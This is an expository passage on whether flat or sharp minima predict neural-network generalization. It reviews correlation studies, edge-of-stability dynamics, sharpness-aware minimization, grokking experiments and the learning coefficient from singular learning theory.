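The model ux₁ + vx₂ shows that a sharpness measure that ignores rewriting may still fail to distinguish solutions that compute different functions. Two such solutions are (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.5). With the pseudo-inverse, tr(G⁻¹H) is 1 at both, and information geometric sharpness is 0 at both. Relative flatness is 1 at the first and 1.25 at the second if the loss is half the squared error, because for linear regression it is the sum of squared weights times a constant. But we cannot use the lower value to predict which solution training reaches, because that depends on whether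 gradient descent runs on u and v or on their square roots.

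## Whether flatness predicts test performance

A ReLU network has sharp copies that compute the same function, but ordinary training rarely produces them. Among networks that people do train, flatter ones might still do better on new data. Researchers test this by training many networks, computing a sharpness measure for each, and checking whether the sharper ones have larger generalization gaps. Their results differ largely because they compare different sets of networks.

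### From two batch sizes to 10,000 networks

In 2017, Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results than training with small ones. This made flatness a popular explanation for good generalization. But batch size has other effects, any of which could explain the difference in test error. In Li and colleagues' plots, adding weight decay made the large-batch minima look flatter than the small-batch ones, but the small-batch ones still had lower test error.

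Jiang and colleagues ran a far larger comparison in 2019. It covered more than 40 measures and over 10,000 trained networks, as Cheng and colleagues recount. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which compares networks two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / number of pairs.

A sharpness measure orders a pair of networks correctly if the sharper network also has the larger generalization gap. The score, τ, is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for guessing. Jiang and colleagues computed τ among networks that differed in only one training setting, then averaged over the settings. Two measures that combine sharpness with weight size scored 0.360 and 0.398, so they ordered about 68% and 70% of pairs correctly. Leaving out the weight size made little difference.

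A measure that predicts test performance well on average can still be wrong nearly every time in some settings. In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues retested the measures and looked at the worst result across settings instead of the average. Some measures did well on average, but none was reliable under every change of settings.

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts generalization in image classifiers trained from scratch and in fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which links images to text, and the language model BERT. Adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate (the step size), which correlated positively with generalization in some experiments and negatively in others. In several cases, the sharper networks made fewer errors on data unlike the training data.

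### Many runs of one recipe

The best recent evidence that flatness predicts test performance comes from networks trained in nearly the same way. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) studied Muon, an optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the strength of the update across its directions. They trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier 64 times each with two versions of Muon, SGD and Adam, using the best settings from a long search.

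At a fixed learning rate, adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalization gap within every optimizer, at 0.45 to 0.69. The largest Hessian eigenvalue correlated less strongly, at 0.27 to 0.49. If adaptive sharpness and the gap are roughly normally distributed, correlations of 0.45 to 0.69 mean that the flatter of two such runs has the smaller gap about 65% to 74% of the time.

The averages for each optimizer show how little of this carries over from one optimizer to another.

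| Learning rate | Optimizer | Validation accuracy | Gap, in points | Largest eigenvalue | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Normalized Muon | 90% | 7 | 69 | 0.0082 |
| Fixed | Decoupled Muon | 90% | 8 | 58 | 0.0096 |
| Fixed | SGD | 80% | 7 | 62 | 0.0206 |
| Fixed | Adam | 87% | 4 | 134 | 0.0193 |
| Falling | Normalized Muon | 94% | 6 | 45 | 0.0071 |
| Falling | Decoupled Muon | 93% | 7 | 13 | 0.0070 |
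| Falling | SGD | 92% | 6 | 3 | 0.0032 |
| Falling | Adam | 92% | 7 | 105 | 0.0056 |

At a fixed learning rate, Adam had the largest eigenvalue and the smallest gap. SGD had more than twice the adaptive sharpness of either Muon version, but their gaps were about the same. When the learning rate fell steadily during training, as is common in practice, Čović and colleagues no longer found the expected correlation even within a single optimizer.

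The correlation appeared only with the fixed learning rate, which gave worse networks than the falling rate. It may have been absent with the falling rate because the gap varied so little between runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points, compared with 0.7 to 5.1 at the fixed rate. A fixed rate also keeps the weights bouncing around until the last step, so the correlation may partly reflect how much they were still moving when each run stopped.

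Čović and colleagues switched to adaptive sharpness, but the runs still clustered separately by optimizer. They infer that this measure doesn't remove every effect of how the network is parameterized. That may be true, but optimizers could also differ in sharpness for reasons unrelated to generalization.

The learning rate can affect how sharp a solution is. In a quadratic valley with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so training diverges if h is above 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found that when gradient descent uses all the data at every step, sharpness, measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, tends to hover around this limit, a behaviour called the edge of stability. The limit is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 for a learning rate of 0.01, so two networks can differ tenfold in sharpness because they were trained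 with different learning rates.

A similar limit holds for Adam once the Hessian is rescaled to match how Adam rescales its steps. Čović and colleagues tested whether the same is true of Muon, using a small fully connected network and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. Muon's rescaled curvature went well above the limit, but training stayed stable. They don't know why, but they suspect that Muon's steps point away from the steepest directions.

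### Sharper networks with better test accuracy

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) varied the training recipe across six conditions, which combined weight decay, SAM and augmentation (randomly rotating and cropping the training images). They kept the starting weights and data order the same across conditions. With ten random seeds, two batch sizes and two learning rates, this gave 240 minima each for ResNet-18 and VGG19.

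The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at one batch size and learning rate. For both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, higher values mean a sharper solution.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
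| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Both flatness measures ranked the six conditions in exactly the wrong order. The sharper networks also did better on corrupted images, and pairs of them trained the same way disagreed less often. Among the networks trained without regularization, however, the flatter ones tended to have smaller gaps between training and test performance. This pattern did not appear among networks trained with augmentation and SAM.

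Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, which can be good or bad. In one experiment, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points. Sharpness rose as they moved the rings closer together, even though every network classified all the test points correctly.

A simpler explanation for at least part of these results may be how confident the networks are. If a two-class network gives the right answer probability p, the curvature of its loss with respect to its output score is p(1 − p). That is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, so two networks can both get every training example right while this curvature differs a hundredfold. Augmentation and rings that nearly touch both make the training set harder to fit, so they probably leave the network less confident after the same amount of training.

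An experiment with random labels supports this reading. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all labels randomized, then measured sharpness on the original images with their correct labels. A network trained this way can only guess on new images, yet its relative flatness was 47, about a hundred times lower than for the best network in the table (lower values mean flatter). The curvature in the last layer depends on the predicted probabilities, not on whether the predictions are right, so a network that is confident but wrong can look very flat. The Fisher–Rao norm, which depends on the labels, rose from 0.03 to 283.

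The pattern was less regular on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. SAM alone raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm. Augmentation raised test accuracy only to 50.8%, but it cut the generalization gap from 50 points to 20 because training accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 71%. A measure can therefore correlate with the gap and still predict test error poorly.

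### Transformers trained with AdamW

The correlation can also reverse within a single optimizer. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and tried 36 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. A larger top Hessian eigenvalue correlated strongly with a smaller gap between training and test loss.

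Weight decay might explain this, because smaller weights can raise the raw curvature without changing the function. Rescaling alone can't explain a similar reversal that Cheng and colleagues found using a Hessian trace that adjusts for the size of each weight. They trained 47 image transformers on CIFAR-100 with AdamW, and in 85% of pairs the network with the higher trace had the smaller gap.

Tuci and colleagues propose replacing the top eigenvalue with the sharpness dimension, which uses all the eigenvalues. If two copies of a network differ slightly along one eigenvector, a gradient step multiplies the difference by |1 − ηh|, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature in that direction. The sharpness dimension is the number of logarithms of these factors that can be added, largest first, before the total becomes negative, plus a fraction for the one that makes it negative. For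 logarithms of 0.5, −0.2 and −0.6, the running totals are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.3, so the dimension is 2 + 0.3/0.6 = 2.5.

Versions of this measure had the most consistent positive correlations with the loss gap across SGD, SGD with momentum and AdamW. This is promising, but the formula includes the step size η, which was varied in the experiments. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the step size itself rather than from the landscape.

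### Larger perturbations and extra measures

How far a flatness measure moves the weights can matter more than how it summarizes the curvature. Cheng and colleagues compared the adjusted Hessian trace, which describes infinitely small moves, with the average rise in loss when random noise changes each weight, typically by half its size. On four kinds of CIFAR-10 network trained with SGD, the trace misordered 55% to 63% of pairs of networks, which is worse than guessing. The large-noise measure misordered only 13% to 21%. On a wide network without batch normalization, however, it misordered 46%, which is little better than guessing.

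Cheng and colleagues get lower error rates when they combine sharpness with a measure of complexity, partly because they then count only the pairs in which one network is lower on both measures, which leaves out difficult pairs. Suppose two unrelated measures each order 80% of pairs correctly. They agree on 68% of pairs and are right in 94% of those, although neither measure has improved. The combination is still useful if its users accept that it gives no answer for the other 32%.

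Output size, the most reliable of their complexity measures, may also have an unfair advantage because they define the gap as test loss minus training loss. Doubling a classifier's outputs doesn't change any predicted label, but it roughly doubles the loss on a confident mistake. Networks with larger outputs can therefore have larger loss gaps without making more errors.

Rényi sharpness, which measures how much the loss's curvature varies across directions, has some of the strongest reported correlations with the gap between training and test loss. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced it, trained ResNets and an image transformer with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay, using both SGD and Adam. Within each architecture, Rényi sharpness had a higher Kendall correlation with that gap than the Hessian trace, the Fisher–Rao norm or adaptive sharpness did.

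However, they computed the measure separately for each layer and reported the value of its parameter α that gave the highest correlation. Picking the best of many options after seeing the gaps makes any measure look better. They gave adaptive sharpness a similar advantage by choosing the best of 13 perturbation sizes, which reduces the bias in the comparison. They also give a rule for choosing α in advance from the Hessian's spectrum. The rule sets α below 1 if the important eigenvalues form several separate clusters and above 1 otherwise, and it agreed with the best α in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. A fairer test would fix the layer and α on one set of networks and then measure the correlation on another.

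### How pooling reverses a correlation

Many of these conflicting results fit Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Network | Recipe | Sharpness | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No augmentation | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | No augmentation | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | No augmentation | 3 | 22 |
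| 4 | Augmentation | 11 | 8 |
| 5 | Augmentation | 12 | 9 |
| 6 | Augmentation | 13 | 10 |

Within each recipe, the gap rises by one point for each unit of sharpness, so the correlation is exactly 1. Across all six networks, the correlation is −0.96, because augmentation raises sharpness by 10 and cuts the gap by 12 points, and these differences between recipes are much larger than the differences within them. If augmentation raised sharpness but left the gaps at 20, 21 and 22, the pooled correlation would be 0.16.

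Pooling networks trained with different recipes can also create a correlation. If one recipe produces networks that are sharper and generalize worse, sharpness will predict the generalization gap across the two recipes even if it doesn't predict the gap among networks trained with the same recipe. A comparison of large and small batches, like the one by Keskar and colleagues, can't rule this out.

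Cheng and colleagues' pairing of sharpness with weight size became much less accurate when they pooled different kinds of network. Even with the large-noise measure, it misordered 30% of comparable pairs across all 152 networks, compared with 3% to 6% within each of the four kinds. Output size held up much better under pooling.

Not every failure is a case of Simpson's paradox. In the Muon study, the correlation vanished among models trained with the same optimizer when the learning rate fell during training. The 47 image transformers all had the same architecture and optimizer, but they differed in learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and a difference in any of these can act like a difference in training recipe.

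### When a sharpness comparison is useful

A sharpness comparison is most trustworthy between networks with the same architecture, data, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and regularization. The networks should also have nearly the same training loss, because otherwise the measure may mainly reflect how confident their predictions are. Even then, it is worth checking whether sharpness correlates with test error on a few runs, using a measure and perturbation size chosen beforehand. Even in the favourable case, the correlations in the Muon study imply that a sharpness comparison would identify the better of two runs roughly two times in three.

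A practitioner with labelled held-out data is usually better off measuring the error directly than predicting it from sharpness. With 10,000 test images and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is only 0.3 percentage points. Sharpness can be more useful when labelled data are too scarce for this, but the scarcity also makes it harder to check whether sharpness predicts error for the training recipe in question.

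Flatness is a poor basis for choosing between optimizers or architectures, or for deciding whether to use augmentation. Even if flatness correlates with performance on ordinary test data, that doesn't justify using it to choose a model for different conditions, because Andriushchenko and colleagues found cases where sharper models performed better on unfamiliar data. Choosing a model for new conditions requires labelled examples from those conditions.

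## Whether training seeks flat solutions, and whether flatness does the choosing

A popular explanation of why networks generalize is that training favours flat solutions over sharp ones, and that these solutions generalize because they are flat. The first claim is partly true, because the step size limits how sharp a solution training can settle at, but the second has much less support.

### The step size limits the curvature

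Training with step size η cannot settle at a minimum where the curvature h exceeds 2/η, because each gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step overshoots the minimum but halves the distance to it, while at 30 each step overshoots and doubles it.

In the two-weight model with loss ½(ab − 1)², the top curvature at a minimum is a² + b². With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the minimum (1, 1) is stable because its curvature is 2, while (10, 0.1) is unstable because its curvature is 100.01. A run that starts at (10, 0.11) multiplies its error by about −9 at each of the first few steps, and the weights soon diverge.

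A smaller step can move training from a sharp minimum to a flatter one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* that gradient descent on this model converges from almost every starting point (a, b) if η is at most 4/(a² + b² + 4) and at most 1/3, and that it ends where a² + b² ≤ 2/η. These limits allow η = 0.03 when training starts at (10, 0.11). The loss first climbs from 0.005 to more than 450, but the weights then settle near (2.5, 0.4), where the top curvature is about 6.4.

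The reason is that each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²(ab − 1)². Infinitely small steps would keep a² − b² at 100, but here the large errors along the way cut it to about 6. In *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version for networks made of single weights multiplied together. They showed that the later training switches to infinitely small steps, the less sharp the solution it would reach.

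The final curvature of 6.4 is far below the limit of 66.7. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a gap this large is common in simple models such as matrix factorization, whereas deep networks end just below the limit. In the two-weight model, the step size helps to predict which weights training will reach, but the function is the same, f(x) = x, at every minimum.

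### Training climbs to the limit

In real networks, gradient descent usually moves into sharper and sharper regions, rather than towards flat ones, until the step size stops it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, computing each gradient from all of them. With a very small step and a squared-error loss, the top Hessian eigenvalue rose almost throughout training. In a VGG network trained with nearly infinitesimal steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

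With a step size of η = 0.01, the small network's top eigenvalue reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector. The swings grew until the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Training then recovered, and the loss kept falling over the long run while the top eigenvalue stayed at or just above the limit. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The eigenvalue immediately started rising again and stopped near 300.

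There are exceptions. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the top eigenvalue typically drops late in training as the network grows more confident. With SGD, the eigenvalue doesn't hover at one value, though larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues say they do not claim any link between this eigenvalue and generalization.

The growing swings do not end in divergence because swinging along the top eigenvector itself lowers the top eigenvalue, as Cohen, Damian and colleagues explain in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). In the two-weight model, suppose a is large and b swings between 1/a + x and 1/a − x. The slope for a is (ab − 1)b, which is x + ax² on one side and −x + ax² on the other. Over two steps the x terms cancel but the ax² terms add up, so a shrinks, and the curvature a² + b² shrinks with it. Once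 the curvature is below the limit, the swings die down and the curvature can rise again. Why it tends to rise in the first place remains unexplained.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives a simple accounting argument for why training has to reach the limit. A step of length d changes the loss by

−½d²(2/η − r),

where r is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. Added up over training, these changes cannot exceed the total amount by which the loss can fall. If the squared step lengths add up to more and more without end, the average of r, weighted by squared step length, must therefore approach 2/η. But a run that settles quickly takes only a limited total of squared steps, and then nothing forces it to the limit. With η = 0.1, gradient descent from (1.1, 1.1) in the two-weight model converges to (1, 1), where the curvature is a tenth of the limit.

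### When the limit chooses between functions

A curvature limit can also affect what a network computes. In the earlier model ux₁ + vx₂, the single training example has inputs 1 and 2 and answer 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the top curvature is 5 at every solution, so the limit cannot favour any of them. If we instead set u = p² and v = q² and train p and q, the top curvature at a solution becomes 4u + 16v, which equals 4 + 8v because u + 2v = 1.

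Training with very small steps, starting from tiny weights, ends close to u = 0, v = 0.5, which is the sharpest solution, with a curvature of 8. With a step size of 0.3, only solutions with v of at most 1/3 are stable, so training is forced to a different function. Whether that function predicts better depends on the true rule. If only the second input matters, the flatter solution predicts worse.

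*Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025) presents cases in which flatness provably favours the right function. One is matrix sensing, the task of recovering a hidden low-rank matrix from random weighted sums of its entries. The model writes the matrix as a product of two others, and many such products fit the data exactly. Given enough weighted sums, all the flattest exact fits give the hidden matrix with high probability. However, the flattest solutions also have nearly the smallest possible weights, so the theorem does not separate the benefit of flatness from the benefit of small weights.

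In their other main case, curve fitting, they train a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 30 noisy data points, each with a single input. With a larger step size, the learned curve has fewer straight pieces. They report a proof that the loss has a very high top curvature at any such network that passes through all the noisy points, so gradient descent cannot settle there unless its steps are extremely small. Flatness clearly affects the learned function here, but by preventing a perfect fit rather than by choosing among perfect fits. The effect is weak near the edges of the data, and with a logistic loss, a limit on the top curvature is not enough to guarantee good generalization.

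### How SAM works

The most direct way to test whether flatness helps is to train for it. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does this with two gradient computations per step. It first computes the gradient g at the current weights w and moves a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖. It then computes the gradient at this higher point and applies it to the original weights:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ρg/‖g‖).

SAM's uphill move approximates a search for the worst loss within a radius ρ. It changes the step more where the curvature is higher. In a valley with curvature h, at a distance x from the bottom, the ordinary slope is hx, but SAM uses h(x + ρ). With x = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, SAM's slope is six times the ordinary one, and in a sharp valley the step far overshoots the bottom.

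Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive an upper limit on the top curvature at which SAM can stay,

(bΓ / (2ρη²))^(1/3),

where b is the batch size and Γ bounds the average size of the gradient. All else equal, doubling the radius lowers this limit by about a fifth. The derivation relies on several approximations near a perfect fit, but 900 networks trained on CIFAR-100 agreed with its direction, since a larger radius generally went with a smaller top eigenvalue. Test accuracy could still fall when the radius became too large.

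SAM can change which inputs a model relies on as well as how flat its solution is. In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) studied a model that computes β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where each coefficient is a product of two weights. When gradient descent trains this model on one example with inputs 1 and 2, the model comes to rely on the larger input. With SAM, it can rely on the smaller input first, and with one version of SAM it can do so permanently. They trace the early preference in standard SAM to the division by ‖g‖ in the uphill move. So if SAM improves a network, flatness is only one possible reason.

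### Flattest solutions that memorize

Wen, Li and Ma, in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023), asked whether the flattest solutions always generalize. Inputs in their task have d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They used d = 30 and 100 training examples. They measured sharpness by the Hessian trace and trained with SAM on one example at a time, a method that earlier theory links to a low trace.

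| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

Biases matter because they let a network use a separate neuron for each training example and output zero for every other input. Without a bias, a ReLU neuron switches on for about half of all inputs, so it is hard to reserve one for each example. Wen and colleagues proved that some of these memorizing networks have the lowest trace of any perfect fit, although they fail on every input outside the training set. A network with four active neurons that computes the rule exactly has the same trace.

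In the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalized much worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Most surprisingly, SAM found a solution that generalizes almost perfectly in the layer-normalized network, even though that network also has memorizing solutions that are as flat as any. Minimizing the trace cannot explain this, because the trace does not distinguish the two kinds of solution. Something else about SAM, or about training in general, must have led it to the solution that generalizes.

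### Penalizing flatness delays generalization

Grokking lets researchers watch a network move from memorizing to generalizing. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic and tracked relative flatness and neural collapse, in which a network's internal features for each class cluster tightly around their average. They computed relative flatness through the upper bound that Opazo later criticized. Clustering began while the network was still memorizing, but the flatness measure fell sharply only when generalization began.

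They changed the training loss to test whether clustering or flatness matters. Discouraging clustering in an image classifier left its validation accuracy unchanged. They then rewarded high values of the flatness measure, which pushes training towards sharp solutions. With this reward applied throughout training, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed around 60%, compared with about 78% without it. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, it was around 38% instead of 43%.

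When Han and colleagues removed the term partway through, accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-10, the flatness measure fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. Fine-tuned language models showed a similar delay and recovery. Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalization, although they also use the weaker phrase "potentially necessary".

This is better evidence than a correlation, because Han and colleagues intervened and performance changed. But the intervention changed more than flatness. Training can also raise the measure by inflating the last layer's weights or making the network less confident. They acknowledge that their term conflicts with cross-entropy, which rewards confidence. They also added standard regularization when they removed the term, which may have contributed to the recovery.

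The claim that flatness is necessary is also hard to reconcile with a network that classifies 60% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, when guessing gets 10%. Mason-Williams and colleagues provide a clearer counterexample: their image classifiers with the highest relative flatness values, meaning the least flat, had the best test accuracy. Han and colleagues note that encouraging flatter solutions does little to improve generalization, so they suggest using relative flatness mainly for diagnosis.

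### SAM alone does not bring on grokking

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, ran the opposite experiment and trained for flatness. Transformers with one or two layers learned addition modulo 97 and modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs. Harwani compared weight decay, SAM, both together and neither, using nine SAM radii and five random seeds. A run counted as switching to generalizing once it got more than 99% of both the training and the unseen sums right.

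None of the 180 runs with SAM alone switched, but 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay did. The table shows averages for the one-layer network on addition modulo 97.

| Training | Runs that switched | Epoch of the switch | Accuracy on unseen sums | Top eigenvalue | Han's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 5 | – | 26% | 0.0017 | 27 |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 0 of 5 | – | 31% | 0.00002 | 0.13 |
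| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 11,169 | Over 99% | 0.16 | 15 |
| Weight decay and SAM, radius 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 5,494 | Over 99% | 0.05 | 17 |
| Weight decay and SAM, radius 1 | 5 of 5 | 2,798 | Over 99% | 0.73 | 741 |

The network trained with SAM alone is thousands of times flatter than the ones that generalize when measured by top eigenvalue, and more than a hundred times flatter by Han's measure. Adding SAM to weight decay made the switch happen up to four times sooner in epochs. Each SAM step needs two gradient computations, so the reduction in computation is closer to a factor of two. With two layers, the largest speed-up in epochs was about two, so SAM barely reduced computation.

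Harwani attributes the speed-up to flatness, but the table does not fit this explanation well. The fastest runs ended with a higher top eigenvalue than the runs with weight decay alone. In the two-layer networks, adding SAM lowered the eigenvalue, often by a factor of a thousand or more, but the speed-up was smaller.

### Equal trace, different weights

To explain why flatness doesn't determine which solution training finds, Harwani builds two networks by hand for the task Wen and colleagues used. Both have one hidden ReLU layer with biases, and a positive number r sets the scale of their weights.

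The memorizing network has one neuron for each training example xᵢ, with incoming weights rxᵢ, bias −r(d − 1) and outgoing weight yᵢ/r, where yᵢ is the right answer. On its own example, the neuron receives rd − r(d − 1) = r, so the network outputs yᵢ. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one coordinate, which lowers the sum by at least 2r and keeps the neuron off.

The simplest generalizing network has four neurons, one for each combination of the first two inputs. The neuron for the combination (z₁, z₂) has incoming weights rz₁ and rz₂, bias −r and outgoing weight z₁z₂/r. Exactly one neuron is on in each case, so the network always outputs the product of the first two inputs.

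At a perfect fit with half the squared error, the Hessian trace is the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training examples. Exactly one neuron is active on each example in both networks. Its outgoing weight contributes r², its incoming weights d/r² and its bias 1/r², so both networks have the trace

r² + (d + 1)/r².

The sums of squared weights differ greatly. With d = 30, 100 training examples and r = 1, each memorizing neuron contributes 30 + 29² + 1 = 872, and each generalizing neuron contributes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

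| | Memorizing network | Generalizing network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100 | 4 |
| Hessian trace | 32 | 32 |
| Sum of squared weights | 87,200 | 16 |
| Top Hessian eigenvalue | 0.32 | Typically 1.3 or more |

Weight decay therefore strongly favors the rule, while the trace favors neither solution. Varma and colleagues explain grokking the same way.

The last row of the table complicates Harwani's account of why SAM speeds up the switch. In the memorizing network, different examples use different neurons, so the trace is spread evenly over 100 directions. In the generalizing network, about 25 examples share each neuron, which concentrates the curvature in fewer directions and makes this network the sharper of the two by top eigenvalue.

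Harwani argues that SAM can dislodge a memorizing solution that gradient descent would leave alone. Under an approximation, SAM acts as if a curvature h were h(1 + γh), where γ grows with the radius. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the stability limit falls from 20 to about 12.4, so a memorizing solution with a top curvature of 15 would be stable under gradient descent but not under SAM. Weight decay can cause this instability by shrinking r, which increases the term (d + 1)/r². But at the same r, the generalizing network's top eigenvalue is at least as high as the memorizing network's, so SAM would dislodge the generalizing network too. The argument shows how SAM could help training leave a memorizing solution, but not why training should then stay at one that generalizes.

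### What the experiments say about cause

Harwani's runs are good evidence that flatness, as usually measured, does not cause generalization by itself. They are weaker evidence about the effect of flatness with everything else held equal. Without weight decay, a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by growing more confident, which also flattens the loss around it. The memorizing networks may therefore look extremely flat mainly because they are extremely confident about the training sums. Harwani criticizes Han and colleagues' measure for depending on confidence, but the top eigenvalue of the cross-entropy loss does too.

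The experiments also do not isolate the effect of weight size. Weight decay limits confidence and changes the whole course of training, and the final weight sizes do not cleanly separate the two groups. In the one-layer runs modulo 113, the reported averages imply a squared weight size of about 4,400 for networks that had switched under weight decay and about 4,700 for those trained with neither method. Harwani notes that other researchers found generalizing solutions with much larger weights using a different optimizer, and limits the causal claim to full-batch training with AdamW and SAM.

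The model with u = p² and v = q² shows why small weights should not replace flatness as a universal explanation for which solution training finds. A little weight decay on u and v favours u = 0.2, v = 0.4, because it keeps u² + v² small. Applied to p and q instead, it favours u = 0, v = 0.5, the sharpest solution in that version, because p² + q² equals u + v. Weight decay chooses between functions in both versions, but the choice depends on how the weights express them.

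Harwani also tested image and text tasks, where networks again passed a chosen accuracy sooner when SAM was added. Some of these thresholds were low, such as 60% for handwritten digits and 54% for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing gets 50%. Weight decay's role is harder to isolate on these tasks, and Harwani doesn't claim to have isolated it. The evidence that weight decay, not flatness, causes generalization comes from small transformers doing modular addition.

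## The learning coefficient: what it measures

Hessian-based flatness measures give little information about the many directions in which a trained network's loss has zero curvature. The learning coefficient, λ, describes these directions too. It is the rate at which the low-loss region around a solution shrinks as the loss threshold decreases. It comes from singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings give the same function. Sumio Watanabe, who founded the theory, reviews it in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022).

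### The volume of nearly optimal weights

Take a solution w* and a small ball around it in which no other weights have lower loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ by how this volume behaves as ε goes to zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

Here c is a positive constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number, often 1. Watanabe's original, global version of the coefficient uses the whole weight space instead of a ball and equals the smallest local value among the best solutions.

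A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly as ε falls, so many weights near the solution are still good enough when ε is tiny. If m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so locating the smaller region takes λ more bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also counted the bits needed to specify a solution, but at one chosen tolerance.

In the table, the weights a and b each run from −1 to 1, and the minimum is at zero.

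| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Volume with loss below ε | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 50w² | 100 | 0.28ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| a² + b² | 2, 2 | πε | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | 0, 0 | 4ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |
| a²b⁴ | 0, 0 | about 8ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |

The losses a²b² and a²b⁴ both have a zero Hessian at the origin but have different values of λ, so no formula that uses only that Hessian can give the correct λ for both. Conversely, w² and 50w² have the same λ, although their curvatures differ by a factor of 50.

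If none of the d eigenvalues is zero, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the eigenvalues' product. Every such solution has λ = d/2, and the curvature affects only c. If an eigenvalue is zero, the same formula gives an infinite volume. Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023), in *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, describe the usual fix of adding a small constant to the zero eigenvalues. This makes the result finite but still ignores the higher-order terms that determine the volume. They do grant, however, that λ is at least half the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

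In the two-weight model with loss ½(ab − 1)², the strip around the curve ab = 1 where the loss is below ε is about 2√ε wide at (1, 1) and 0.28√ε wide at (10, 0.1), which is seven times narrower. For small ε, the width is proportional to √ε at every point on the curve, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2 everywhere on it. The Hessian trace, however, varies along the curve, with a minimum of 2 and no upper limit.

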